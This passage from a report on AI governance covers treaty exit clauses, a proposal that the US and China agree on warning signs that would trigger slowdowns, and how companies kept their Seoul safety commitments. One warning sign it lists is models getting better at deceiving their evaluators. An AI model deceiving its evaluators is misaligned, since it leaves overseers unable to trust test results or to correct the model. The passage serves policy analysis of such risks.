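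An easy exit makes it safer to sign first, because a state that catches its rival cheating can leave before falling far behind. It also makes every state's commitment less reliable, as Canada's departure from Kyoto showed. A government planning to leave could prepare in secret before giving notice, and Finke expects companies to prepare during the five years if they think the limits will lapse. Finke would drop the exit clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

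### Brakes instead of a speed limit

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate how fast AI should move. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at deceiving their evaluators, or a sudden jump in the computing power a developer uses. If they showed that dangerous capabilities were arriving faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. The two governments would not have to agree on censorship, surveillance or military AI. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and have serious enough consequences, that each side is better off complying.

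Chan likewise told China Daily that the two countries could reduce the risks without broad trust.

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, in which governments inspect one another's controls on money laundering and publicly list countries that fall short. In an earlier Fortune article, she urged governments to use people who have coordinated parties that distrust each other. The task force shows that governments can cooperate without trust, but its listings hurt small countries because they need access to foreign banks, and nobody could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

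Her plan removes the argument about who moves first, since both governments would accept the brakes at the same moment. But the brakes might not affect both at once, because the country that is ahead will probably see the warning signs first. If only that country has to stop, its rival catches up, but if both have to stop, the one behind stays behind without having reached the danger. An agreement would have to settle which countries must stop, and do so before the first warning, when neither side could be quite sure which of them would be ahead.

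### The Seoul commitments

Companies have already made promises that don't depend on anyone else's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to define which risks it would consider intolerable and explain how it would test for them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

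These pledges resembled those made under the Paris Agreement. Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, including the best-known American developers but none of the Chinese ones. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and finished it six months later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise to be open, which the company denied.

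AI companies have kept their promise to publish safety frameworks better than their promise to stop if the risks are too high. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic backed away from its pledge to pause in February 2026. Both companies had promised restraint without conditions and then made it depend on their competitors, as the US Senate had done with climate limits in 1997. The Seoul text contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.
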